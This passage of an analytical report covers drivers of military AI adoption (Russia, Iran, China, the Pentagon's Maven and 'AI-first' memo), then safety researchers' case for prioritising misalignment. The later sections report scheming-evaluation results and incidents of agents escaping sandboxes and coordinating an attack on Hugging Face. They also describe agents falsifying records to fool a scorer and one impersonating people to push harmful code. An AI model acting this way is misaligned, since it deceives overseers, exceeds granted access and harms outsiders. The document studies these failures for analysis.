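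The obvious fix is to connect the databases, which may lead to more use of AI. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and alert a person to anything odd. Such a check might have flagged the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, put the responsibility on people, telling the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

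AI's role is better documented in an error that killed no one. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes how, that spring, a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program set off plans to intercept the ship in the Middle East.

The incident began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about the manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* (2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This second use may have done as much damage as the first,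 because officers trust reports in that format and could not see that a chatbot had written this one.

Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found out where it had come from. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, adds that one source said AI tools had invented things in other intelligence work too. Several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust such tools without questioning them enough.

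CNN relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", and the Pentagon did not comment. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. There is no sign that Maven was involved, but the episode shows that careful control of a targeting platform is not enough, because an analyst using a chatbot outside it can still start a military operation. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot malfunctioned and got the cargo wrong, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

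### Iran's weapons and its use of AI

Iran is dangerous even without advanced AI. Its ballistic missiles can reach Israel and the Gulf, and its Shahed drones are cheap enough to launch in large numbers. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Iran supplied the drones to Russia, and President Zelenskyy said in March 2026 that Russia was now sending Russian-made Shaheds to Iran. If he is right, Iran could get Russian improvements such as machine vision.

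Thousands of strikes did not end the threat from Iran. CNN (2026) reported at the end of August, six months into the war, that American forces were still destroying rocket launchers on Larak Island, in the Strait of Hormuz, and that the United Arab Emirates said it had responded to an Iranian drone over its waters. The British navy's monitoring center recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in the region in November. Iran regularly says that tankers have hit its mines, though it rarely offers evidence. Faster targeting helps only against weapons that forces can find, and mines and small launchers are easy to hide.

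There is much less evidence that Iran itself uses AI. British concern about Iranian hackers does not show that they use it, because hackers can do a lot of damage without AI. One documented case is from May 2024, when OpenAI reported that Iranian, Russian and Chinese operators had tried to use its tools to spread propaganda and had not achieved much, according to Erem News, an Arabic-language outlet. This was misuse of an American product. Language models have improved greatly in the more than two years since, so the poor results then are weak evidence of what Iranian operators could do now.

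The Shahed is therefore the more important problem for military planners, and it indirectly creates demand for AI. The Gulf states now faced the same kind of drone that Russia had been using against Ukraine.

That made Ukraine's experience valuable. In early March the United States asked Kyiv for help against Iranian drones, even though it had stopped giving Ukraine direct military aid. Ukraine sent about 200 specialists to help coordinate air defenses in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and some reportedly worked with American troops to protect bases in Jordan. Zelenskyy's chief negotiator went to discuss sales of interceptor drones, and by mid-March Ukraine had offered joint production to the United States and European partners.

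Ukrainian officers were alarmed to hear that Gulf crews had launched as many as eight Patriot interceptors at a single target, sometimes a cheap drone, and that defenders had used SM-6 missiles costing $6 million each against Shaheds. Ukraine fires two Patriots at a ballistic missile and tries to save them for that purpose. By one estimate, its interceptor drones and jamming equipment cost about a thousandth as much as a Patriot missile. The officers also noticed that the Gulf batteries stood in the open and did not move, which made them easy targets.

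Much of this advice, such as hiding batteries and saving expensive missiles for the targets that require them, concerned training and organization, not AI. AI matters for the interceptors. A Gulf state that buys one trained on Ukraine's images of Shaheds can benefit from years of footage that it could not have collected itself.

### What the Pentagon bought before the war and after it

The order of events is the simplest evidence on whether Iran caused the Pentagon to adopt AI targeting. CSIS, Engadget and Defense One (2026) report most of the main events.

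| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon founds Project Maven |
| September 2024 | Palantir announces an Army contract, worth up to nearly $100 million over five years, to improve the Maven Smart System |
| May 2025 | The ceiling of Palantir's Pentagon contract for Maven passes $1 billion |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the Pentagon to become "AI-first" |
| February 28, 2026 | The war with Iran begins |
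| March 9, 2026 | Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg announces that the Maven Smart System will become a permanent program with its own place in the budget |
| May 2026 | Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agree to offer the Pentagon their AI technologies |

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 users by May 2026. That growth was well under way before the first strike on Iran. A Georgia Tech scholar and former intelligence officer argues that the United States could use AI in this war only because it had invested for decades in infrastructure and skilled people.

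Feinberg made his decision nine days after the war began. A large bureaucracy has very little time in nine days to draw a lesson from combat and write it into its budget, so the plan was probably already in preparation. The reasons CSIS quotes from his memo don't mention Iran. He wanted to keep an advantage in making decisions and to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services, which the Pentagon has been trying to do since 2019. The Pentagon gives the same purpose in its 2027 budget request for the $2.3 billion it seeks for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. Știrile ProTV reports that officials name China when they name an enemy they must not fall behind.

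Iran still had some influence on the Pentagon's use of AI targeting before 2026. Project Maven began by sorting drone footage from the Middle East, and in 2024 American forces used the system for strikes in Iraq and Syria and against the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen. Iran and its partners gave the Pentagon practice with the system and a reason to keep working on it. But the Pentagon would have had other places to practice, and it was planning for a larger war in the long term.

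The war mainly gave supporters of AI targeting a large, visible example. On March 11 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI tools helped his leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Stanley praised Maven at a Palantir conference the next day. The CFR speaker thought other armed forces would also learn from the strikes what such systems can do. The example probably sped up adoption, but it is hard to say by how much because the Pentagon was already moving fast. The May agreements, for instance, followed both the war and Hegseth's January order, and the order alone could explain them.

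The failures did not slow adoption much either. After the *Los Angeles Times* described the outdated databases behind the Minab strike, the Pentagon announced an initiative for AI agents. The war with Iran therefore mostly tested American targeting software and added momentum to its adoption. The Gulf states, by contrast, sought Ukrainian interceptors because Iranian drones were already hitting them.

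## How much of the adoption Russia and Iran explain

The claim that Russia and Iran drive military AI can mean three things. A threat explains a program's origin if nobody would have started the program without it. It explains the program's direction if planners chose its purpose with that enemy in mind, such as shooting down Shahed drones. It explains the program's urgency if the program would exist anyway, but later or on a smaller scale. How much each of these applies differs from country to country.

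| Country | Adversary in official texts | AI program tied to it | What the threat explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Russia | Brave1 Dataroom, interceptor drones, SPECTR | Origin, direction and urgency |
| United Kingdom | Russia first, then China, with Iran a "regional disruptor" | Atlantic Bastion, Digital Targeting Web | Direction and urgency, and the origin of Atlantic Bastion |
| NATO's eastern members | Russia | European Drone Defence Initiative | Origin, direction and urgency |
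| Israel | Iran and its allies | The Gospel, targeting software best known from Gaza | Some of the direction |
| Gulf states | Iran | Interceptor drones sought from Ukraine | Origin, direction and urgency |
| United States | None in the AI order of January 2026, China in the defense strategy | Maven Smart System and seven newer projects | Some of the urgency |

### Countries under attack and their allies

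Ukraine shows how much a threat can speed up the adoption of military technology. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article from the US Army War College's press, describes a Ukrainian procurement system that looks nothing like a peacetime one. Civilian fundraisers pay for equipment within days. The Brave1 program moves commercial drones and vision software into combat within weeks, and developers work close to the units and update the software under fire. Western defense programs typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Part of the gap exists because a small drone is much easier to field than a large aircraft. But Ruzic thinks allies cannot copy the whole system, because Ukrainians tolerate its risks only while their country's existence is at stake.

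Luke Pollard, the British minister for defence readiness, called Ukraine "a laboratory for war" and wanted British procurement to take two years instead of six. He reported that British drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. Russia explains those deliveries, but it explains less of Britain's spending on AI itself, for which the government named no enemy.

At least one European program, France's, began before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the French strategy to 2019. The French armed forces ministry argued that year that without AI it would miss a major technological turning point and lose its operational advantage. In 2024 the government created an agency to coordinate the work. Russia was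 already a threat in 2019, having seized Crimea in 2014, but the reasons France gave concerned the technology. The 2022 invasion can at most have sped up an existing plan.

Iran's effect on adoption is hardest to judge in Israel. Iran is Israel's most powerful enemy, but the Gospel drew attention as a tool for choosing targets in Gaza, where Israel was fighting Hamas. The Pentagon counts Hamas as part of Iran's "Axis of Resistance", according to Kurdistan24's *Pentagon Strategy Mandates European Self-Reliance and Prioritizes U.S. Homeland Defense*, so Iran indirectly has some influence on how such software is used. But an army that fights armed groups in dense cities would probably have wanted it anyway. Iran's effect is easier to judge in the Gulf states, which are already under Iranian attack.

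### The Pentagon's race without a named rival

In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole US military to become an "AI-first" force. His aim was to speed up "America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). He called this a race and told officials that "speed wins". He considered delay a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" and wanted them to weigh such trade-offs "as if we were at war".

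Seven projects are meant to lead the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Three cover combat (new ways of fighting with AI, agents for battle management, and simulation), two cover intelligence and deterrence, and two put commercial models and AI agents into the daily work of the Pentagon's three million staff. None of them depends on a particular enemy. An AI agent that fills in forms, for example, is equally useful whether the threat comes from Russia or China.

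The unclassified text refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but names no country. A classified annex, sent out separately, may be more specific. The public text attributes the race's faster pace to commercial AI innovation in the American private sector. Hegseth wants new models to reach soldiers soon after release. He worries that soldiers will have older models than ordinary customers do, which would remain a concern even if every hostile state stopped working on AI.

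Hegseth demanded wartime urgency seven weeks before the war with Iran began and six days after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Grantland and colleagues report that those forces used Claude in the operation, the first use of a commercial model of this kind in a classified US mission, though the details remain unconfirmed. If the report is right, that first use had nothing to do with Russia or Iran.

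The Pentagon published its 2026 National Defense Strategy two weeks after the memo. The strategy's four priorities, in order, are defending the American homeland, deterring China, getting allies to do more, and rebuilding the defense industry. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* concludes that the strategists do not treat a conventional war with Russia as a major reason for the size and shape of US forces.

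The United States' 2026 National Defense Strategy calls Russia a "persistent but manageable threat to NATO's eastern members". The previous strategy, from 2022, had tied NATO's military modernization to the Russian threat, as a comparison in The Watch shows. The new strategy leaves Europe's conventional defense mainly to Europeans, on the grounds that NATO members other than the United States together have 13 times Russia's economic output. Clapp and Engel (2026), in *The United States' 2026 National Defence Strategy*, a briefing for the European Parliament, note that the strategy still covers Russia's nuclear arsenal and its undersea, space and cyber capabilities, which can reach the United States.

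The Pentagon's strategy gives Iran more space than earlier strategies did, but presents it as a beaten enemy. Kurdistan24 quotes the Pentagon's judgment that the Iranian regime was "weaker and more vulnerable than it has been in decades". Five weeks later, the United States attacked Iran. Officials who held that view in January are unlikely to have planned a long-term AI program around Iran.

This is good evidence about which wars the Pentagon was preparing for, but weaker evidence about why it bought any particular software. Clapp and Engel point out that the strategy mentions technological change only briefly, whereas the 2018 strategy discussed it at length. The ranking may also not last. Matthew Kroenig, in Atlantic Council's *Scowcroft Strategy Scorecard*, warned that it risked downplaying Russia and Iran. He noted that several administrations had hoped to do less in Europe and the Middle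 East, but crises there stopped them. Events soon supported his warning about Iran. In Europe, the Pentagon appears to have kept to its plan so far. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, saw a "quiet retreat from European defense" in a September report to Congress.

### China as the rival explanation

China explains American adoption of military AI better than Russia or Iran does, and has done so for longer. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Pentagon said in its 2018 AI strategy that it needed AI in weapons to defend the country against "near-peer adversaries". The term then included Russia as well as China, because the defense strategy of the same year gave the two countries equal weight. Russia was therefore a larger part of the early reasons for American military AI than it is of the current ones.

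American planners then began to treat Russia and China differently. The 2022 strategy described Russia as an "acute threat" and China as the "pacing threat", the rival against which the United States measures its own forces. According to reports cited by CSIS, secret guidance from March 2025 called China the "sole pacing threat" and made an invasion of Taiwan the scenario to prepare for. *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that in December 2025, about two weeks before Hegseth's memo, the Pentagon described China's military buildup as "historic". Grantland and colleagues find that competition with China motivated the AI policies of both the Biden and Trump administrations, though the two differed sharply on regulation and on working with other countries.

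The memo may omit China partly for diplomatic reasons. CSIS reports that arguments inside the administration about China, during trade talks with Beijing, delayed the national strategy documents that autumn. Officials negotiating a trade deal had a reason not to name China as the enemy in an AI race. This is only an inference, but it is a reason not to conclude from the omission that China was unimportant to the memo's policy.

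The case for China has a gap because nobody outside the country knows how good its military AI is. Citing a Brookings Institution report, Grantland and colleagues write that outsiders could not assess the maturity of these weapons with high confidence. None of the weapons has been used in combat, whereas Ukrainian engineers have examined Russia's V2U drones. American planners are responding to what China might be able to do in a future war, and because that danger has not been measured, it can justify almost any amount of preparation.

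The threat from China can also justify an emphasis on speed. Ruzic discusses two articles in China's main military newspaper, from 2023 and 2025, in which Wang Ronghui proposes "dissipative warfare", which means sensing, deciding and acting in a continuous loop to disrupt an enemy faster than its procedures can cope. In Ruzic's reading, Wang wants to exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review and certification. An American official who takes this seriously has a reason to cut review times, regardless of what Iran does. But two newspaper articles don't show that China has a working system, and Ruzic admits that he infers how Chinese institutions work from public signs.

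### Products, money and staff

Some of the adoption doesn't depend on having an enemy. The clearest example is GenAI.mil, one of Hegseth's seven projects, which gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), it went online 54 days after the launch order. By August 2026 it had 1.7 million active users, who had built 100,000 AI agents. The author worked on the project at Google, one of its suppliers, so some of the enthusiasm should be discounted, and the number of users doesn't show how much the tool helps them. The speed of the launch is more informative. Ukraine's programs move in weeks because of an invasion. The Pentagon managed a similar pace because companies had already built the product.

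Private money makes this adoption possible. Hegseth's memo directs the Pentagon to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that investors are putting into American AI, a sum no defense ministry could easily match. Start-ups now supply armed forces and have their own reasons to persuade them that AI is urgent. SIPRI warns that small units that buy AI without expert advice may not recognize industry hype. Start-ups may mention Russia or China in their sales pitches, but they would seek military customers anyway because they have investors to satisfy.

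A force that is short of people has a stronger reason to adopt AI, but may be worse at adopting it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the Pentagon's workforce is shrinking, and that without AI tools it could end up with too few people for the old way of working and no new way to replace it. This argument is more about office work than combat. On the battlefield, recruitment matters most in Ukraine, where Russia is the cause of the shortage. But SIPRI lists the lack of staff who understand AI among the things that make AI hard to buy.

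The effect of falling drone costs on adoption is harder to separate from the effect of Russia and Iran, because those two states have shown what cheap drones can do. Ruzic cites trackers of public footage that had counted roughly 2,800 strikes by Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, by mid-2024. Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 percent, which is probably too high, since neither governments nor trackers have a full record of the failures. Each Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often hits equipment worth millions. An American MQ-9 Reaper drone, designed mainly to watch and strike from high altitude, costs more than $30 million.

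Paul Scharre of CNAS, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, wrote in June that affordable drones and AI are helping smaller states and armed groups close the gap with the United States (Scharre, 2026). He described the conflict with Iran as the first time the United States had experienced this. Hegseth speaks of building on an American lead, but Scharre expects no such advantage in drones and AI. If he is right, Russia and Iran are early users of weapons that many others will soon have, and any country with airfields or ports to protect will want cheap automated defenses, whoever its enemies are.

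### A competition over adoption

Scharre also disputes the term "arms race", which usually means that rivals keep increasing their military spending or stocks of weapons in response to each other. In CNAS (2021), he argues that military AI competition does not meet this traditional definition. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1 percent of the US defense budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed force that works out how to use the technology best, even if it was not the first to get it.

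The budget figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies pay for most of the development of frontier models and a military can use very expensive AI without much of the cost appearing in its accounts. Hegseth's memo uses the phrase "AI arms race", and Scharre himself fears a race in speed, where each side hands more decisions to machines because the other might do so first. He is more convincing on what slows adoption by armed forces. Scharre (2026) argued in March that the obstacles in the Pentagon are bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists uncomfortable change, rather than ethical worries. The Carnegie Endowment has published an Army aviation officer's study of the barriers to adoption, with autonomous drones as the example.

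If the obstacles to adoption are mostly internal, a foreign threat matters because it adds urgency, which gives leaders a reason to override those obstacles. Any frightening rival would have about the same effect, and Hegseth could give his order without naming one.

### If neither threat existed

It is hard to work out what would have happened without these threats, because without a hostile Russia there would be no war in Ukraine, and that war has influenced the direction even of programs meant for other enemies. Planners who worry about China study it to learn which drones work, and Western companies use it to prove their products. Ruzic mentions Bumblebee drones, funded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which can steer themselves through the last part of an attack and had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. In July 2025 Ukraine formally invited foreign manufacturers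 to test their weapons in combat.

Some programs would probably exist even without the threats from Russia and Iran. Commercial products and office work are enough to explain GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's project for office agents. The French strategy would exist too, and so would Maven, because the backlog of drone footage and the prospect of a war with China would have been reason enough to build it.

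Other programs would lose their purpose without the threats from Russia and Iran. Ukraine would have no reason to train interceptors on images of Shaheds, and the Gulf states would have no reason to buy those interceptors. Britain would hardly be building Atlantic Bastion without Russian submarines, and the European Commission would probably not have promised a drone defense network so soon if the Polish border had been quiet that year.

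Some programs fall in between, such as Britain's Digital Targeting Web and the Pentagon's work on drone swarms. Without the threats from Russia and Iran, they would still exist but would be slower or different. China is reason enough to want both, but the war in Ukraine gave planners evidence of what works that they would otherwise have had to get from exercises.

Peace with Russia and Iran would therefore reduce demand for interceptors and small recognition models much more than demand for frontier models. The Pentagon wants the newest models mainly because of China and the companies that make the models, and a ceasefire would not remove either reason.

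## Why safety researchers put misaligned AI first

Safety researchers worry most about frontier models, the same models that the Pentagon wants to give soldiers soon after release. They put misalignment first because they think it could lead to a loss of control that nobody can reverse, and because the companies that build the models cannot yet rule that out. Few of these researchers claim that misalignment is the most likely way for AI to do harm, or that it will kill people sooner than a war.

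### The argument and its weak points

The argument has four steps, starting with how developers train a large language model. Software scores the model's answers or actions and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers don't write goals into the model, and the score depends only on what the model does, so two goals that produce the same behavior in training get the same score, as in the game with the coin.

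The argument for worrying about misaligned AI only requires systems that steer toward an outcome, and developers build AI agents to do that. Some people object that a language model has no goals at all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports both sides of this dispute from a panel of experts on AI risk. One panelist wrote that any harm would come from "human values imprinted into the model". Another answered with an anecdote from social media about a coding agent that deleted part of a live database while working through a checklist it had written for itself. A company that loses data this way is harmed whether or not the agent really had a goal.

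The second step is that the outcome may only resemble the one people wanted, as with the agent that tidied the inbox. If a developer rewards a model for passing automatic checks on its software, the model may find a way to pass without making the software work. Researchers call this reward hacking. More capable models will probably misread their instructions less often, as optimists point out, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want. This helps explain why current models mostly do what users ask. But a model can represent what someone wants without acting on it, just as a student who cheats in an exam usually knows what the examiner meant.

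Third, many goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any difficult task does better with more computing power and access, and worse if someone interrupts it or changes its instructions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who fear this are projecting onto machines a drive to dominate that evolution gave to animals. He sees no need for engineers to build one in. The argument also fits an idealized agent that pursues one goal without limit much better than it fits today's agents, which mostly finish a task and stop. Defenders answer that it requires no drive to dominate. Extra access can be useful even for a limited task, and customers keep asking for agents that can work on longer tasks.

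Finally, mistakes become harder to reverse as AI becomes more capable. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company can often restore it from a backup. A much more capable agent could copy itself to other computers, or hide what it had done until people depended on the result. However, abilities may grow gradually enough for smaller failures to give warning. One of Saeri and colleagues' panelists expected many narrow agents, each running something like a power grid or a company's sales, to cause limited damage long before any single system could cause a catastrophe. Gradual growth helps if people see the failures and fix the causes, but it helps less if a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test.

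The argument needs all four steps, so doubt about any of them lowers the chance that the whole argument holds. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 24 percent, and someone more doubtful could easily arrive at a few percent. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters in a tournament on existential risks put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3 percent. That is a very large chance for extinction, though it would be small for most other harms. A researcher can therefore put misalignment first while thinking it will probably not end in disaster.

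### Models that behave better in tests

In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on the study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Nobody can observe a secret aim directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly 13 percent of the time and the smaller o4-mini 8.7 percent. After the researchers trained both models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 percent.

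Some of this improvement may have occurred only because the models suspected they were being tested, which would make it less reassuring. After the training, the models stated more often in their written reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers changed this reasoning so that a model treated the situation as real, covert actions became more common.

The scenarios were artificial and both models are now well behind the frontier, so the study is a poor guide to how often current models deceive people. Its warning about the method still applies. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

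### The Hugging Face breach

The clearest evidence of reward hacking in 2026 comes from a July evaluation in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept it apart from the others. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

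*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. The three had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Their descriptions of what an agent believed or wanted are based mostly on that reasoning.

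The trouble began because ExploitGym's makers had unintentionally included tasks with flaws that nobody could exploit in the intended way. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within four hours of making contact, they had a method that worked for every task, according to Greenblatt (2026). But they thought the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers and disqualify them. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but hundreds of agents spent several days trying to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal the answers.

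The agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to the report.

The details only partly fit the third step of the argument. The agents sought access that nobody had given them and tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, though these were small trials that a reader could easily spot. However, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which doesn't look like a drive for self-preservation. The falsified records were aimed at a scoring program, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. The records would still mislead an overseer who relied on them.

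OpenAI set some of the investigation's limits. The investigators spent six days at the company, which could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Because there was so much text, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Their agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13, when the period under investigation ended.

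The activity in May matters for the first step of the argument because, if agents that cheated together scored well in training, the training would have made cheating more likely. Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether this happened. METR has since asked for independent investigations to trace misbehavior to the training runs that may have reinforced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

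### The British institute's 122 runs

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, across seven models, of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, spread across 10 of the runs.

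| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs behind these figures were not independent, so the figures don't establish a rate of about one in five for Mythos 5. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials that earlier ones had left behind.

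In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the volunteer in charge to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the software case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

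AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as evaluators commonly do to find out what a model can do. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its task to solve the exercise.

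The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The name suits an agent that fulfills a request in a way the person who made it would never have accepted.

### What the incidents are evidence of

Faulty tasks cannot explain everything these agents did. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended and still went outside it. Nor had anyone asked it to deceive a stranger. A skeptic can say that the agents hacked because people told them to, and the faulty tasks support this reading, since an agent with no legitimate way to succeed will either fail or do something illegitimate. But real work also includes impossible tasks, and a person who gives one to an agent would want it to report the problem.

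The two incidents may not both count as misalignment under the stricter definition that Shah and colleagues use, which requires that the system knowingly went against its developer's intent. The Hugging Face agents meet that test fairly clearly, because they wrote that the attack was outside their task. AISI cannot say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed they were part of a fictional exercise. An agent that mistakes a real person for a fictional one has made an error closer to a malfunction, although the effect on that person would be much the same.

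Both cases show that misaligned behavior already exists in frontier models and that separate agents can support each other in it. Neither was a lasting loss of control. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert. At OpenAI, activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of July 13, after many of the agents' runs had ended. The agents were persistent and organized themselves with some skill, but nothing in the published findings suggests that they could have withstood a determined effort to shut them down, so the fourth step of the argument is still a forecast.

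How much the incidents should change that forecast depends on what one expected before. One of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might also be the last, in the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The worry is that a more capable system might do the same thing without anyone finding out. An optimist could reply that people did find out, and that OpenAI and AISI now know what to fix. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions while a test is running, and it no longer gives agents internet access by default.

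AISI concludes that agents used in internal research or given privileged access can cause harm, as can people who misuse public products. A military that used frontier models to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks would probably run them much as AISI did, with the filters off and hacking as the task.

### Where experts place misalignment

Saeri and colleagues' study is the best recent evidence on how specialists rank misalignment against other AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants assessed 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they estimated the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate for a world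 that carries on as before and another for a world that takes pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel ranked misalignment below weapons and cyberattacks for the chance of catastrophe, and misalignment was not among the five risks with the highest average severity. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, and misalignment was again outside the top five.

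The gap between the two is small, however, and the categories make it hard to interpret. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse or misalignment, so some of the concern about misaligned AI fell under that heading. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both state weapons programs and lone criminals with ordinary AI tools, so we can't tell from the result how the panel would rank Russia or Iran.

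The five-year horizon also affects the ranking. An expert who expects the danger from misalignment to peak in the 2030s would give it a low figure for the years to 2030 but could still consider it the worst risk overall.

The percentages may be unreliable. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and in earlier research, domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records did. Misalignment was among the risks the panel disagreed about most, because there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. The last round also ended eight months before the incidents of July 2026, which may have changed some experts' views.

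Bengio and colleagues say in their international report, which draws on a wide range of scientific opinion, that experts are divided over how likely loss of control is, and they do not settle on a probability. Their reassuring judgment from February applied only to the models available then.

Much of the division comes from disagreement about how soon AI will match people at most work. Shah and colleagues plan for the possibility that it happens by 2030. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median answer was 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when machines could fully take over every occupation. The two questions are so similar that the gap of almost 70 years suggests the respondents' views were unsettled, so neither date is strong evidence of what will happen. The answers are also three years old,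 and AI has improved a great deal since.

The Federation of American Scientists divides the wider debate about AI into three camps. The "mirage" camp considers AI overhyped and worries about fraud, wasted money and premature use. The "normal technology" camp compares AI to electricity, a powerful technology that took decades to spread, and worries about brittle systems and people who trust them too much. The "autonomous power" camp takes the four-step argument seriously. An official in the second camp would fund training for the officers who use a targeting system, while one in the third would first want to know whether anyone can control its model.

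The best-known skeptics don't fit neatly into these camps. LeCun expects AI to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but not through large language models, and he thinks engineers can design such systems to stay within limits. If he is right about language models, improving them doesn't bring the danger closer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubts that these models will lead to general intelligence, because they remain unreliable, but he has long called for strict regulation of AI. Someone can therefore reject the forecast of superhuman AI and still object to giving current models more access and authority.

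## The argument over which danger should come first

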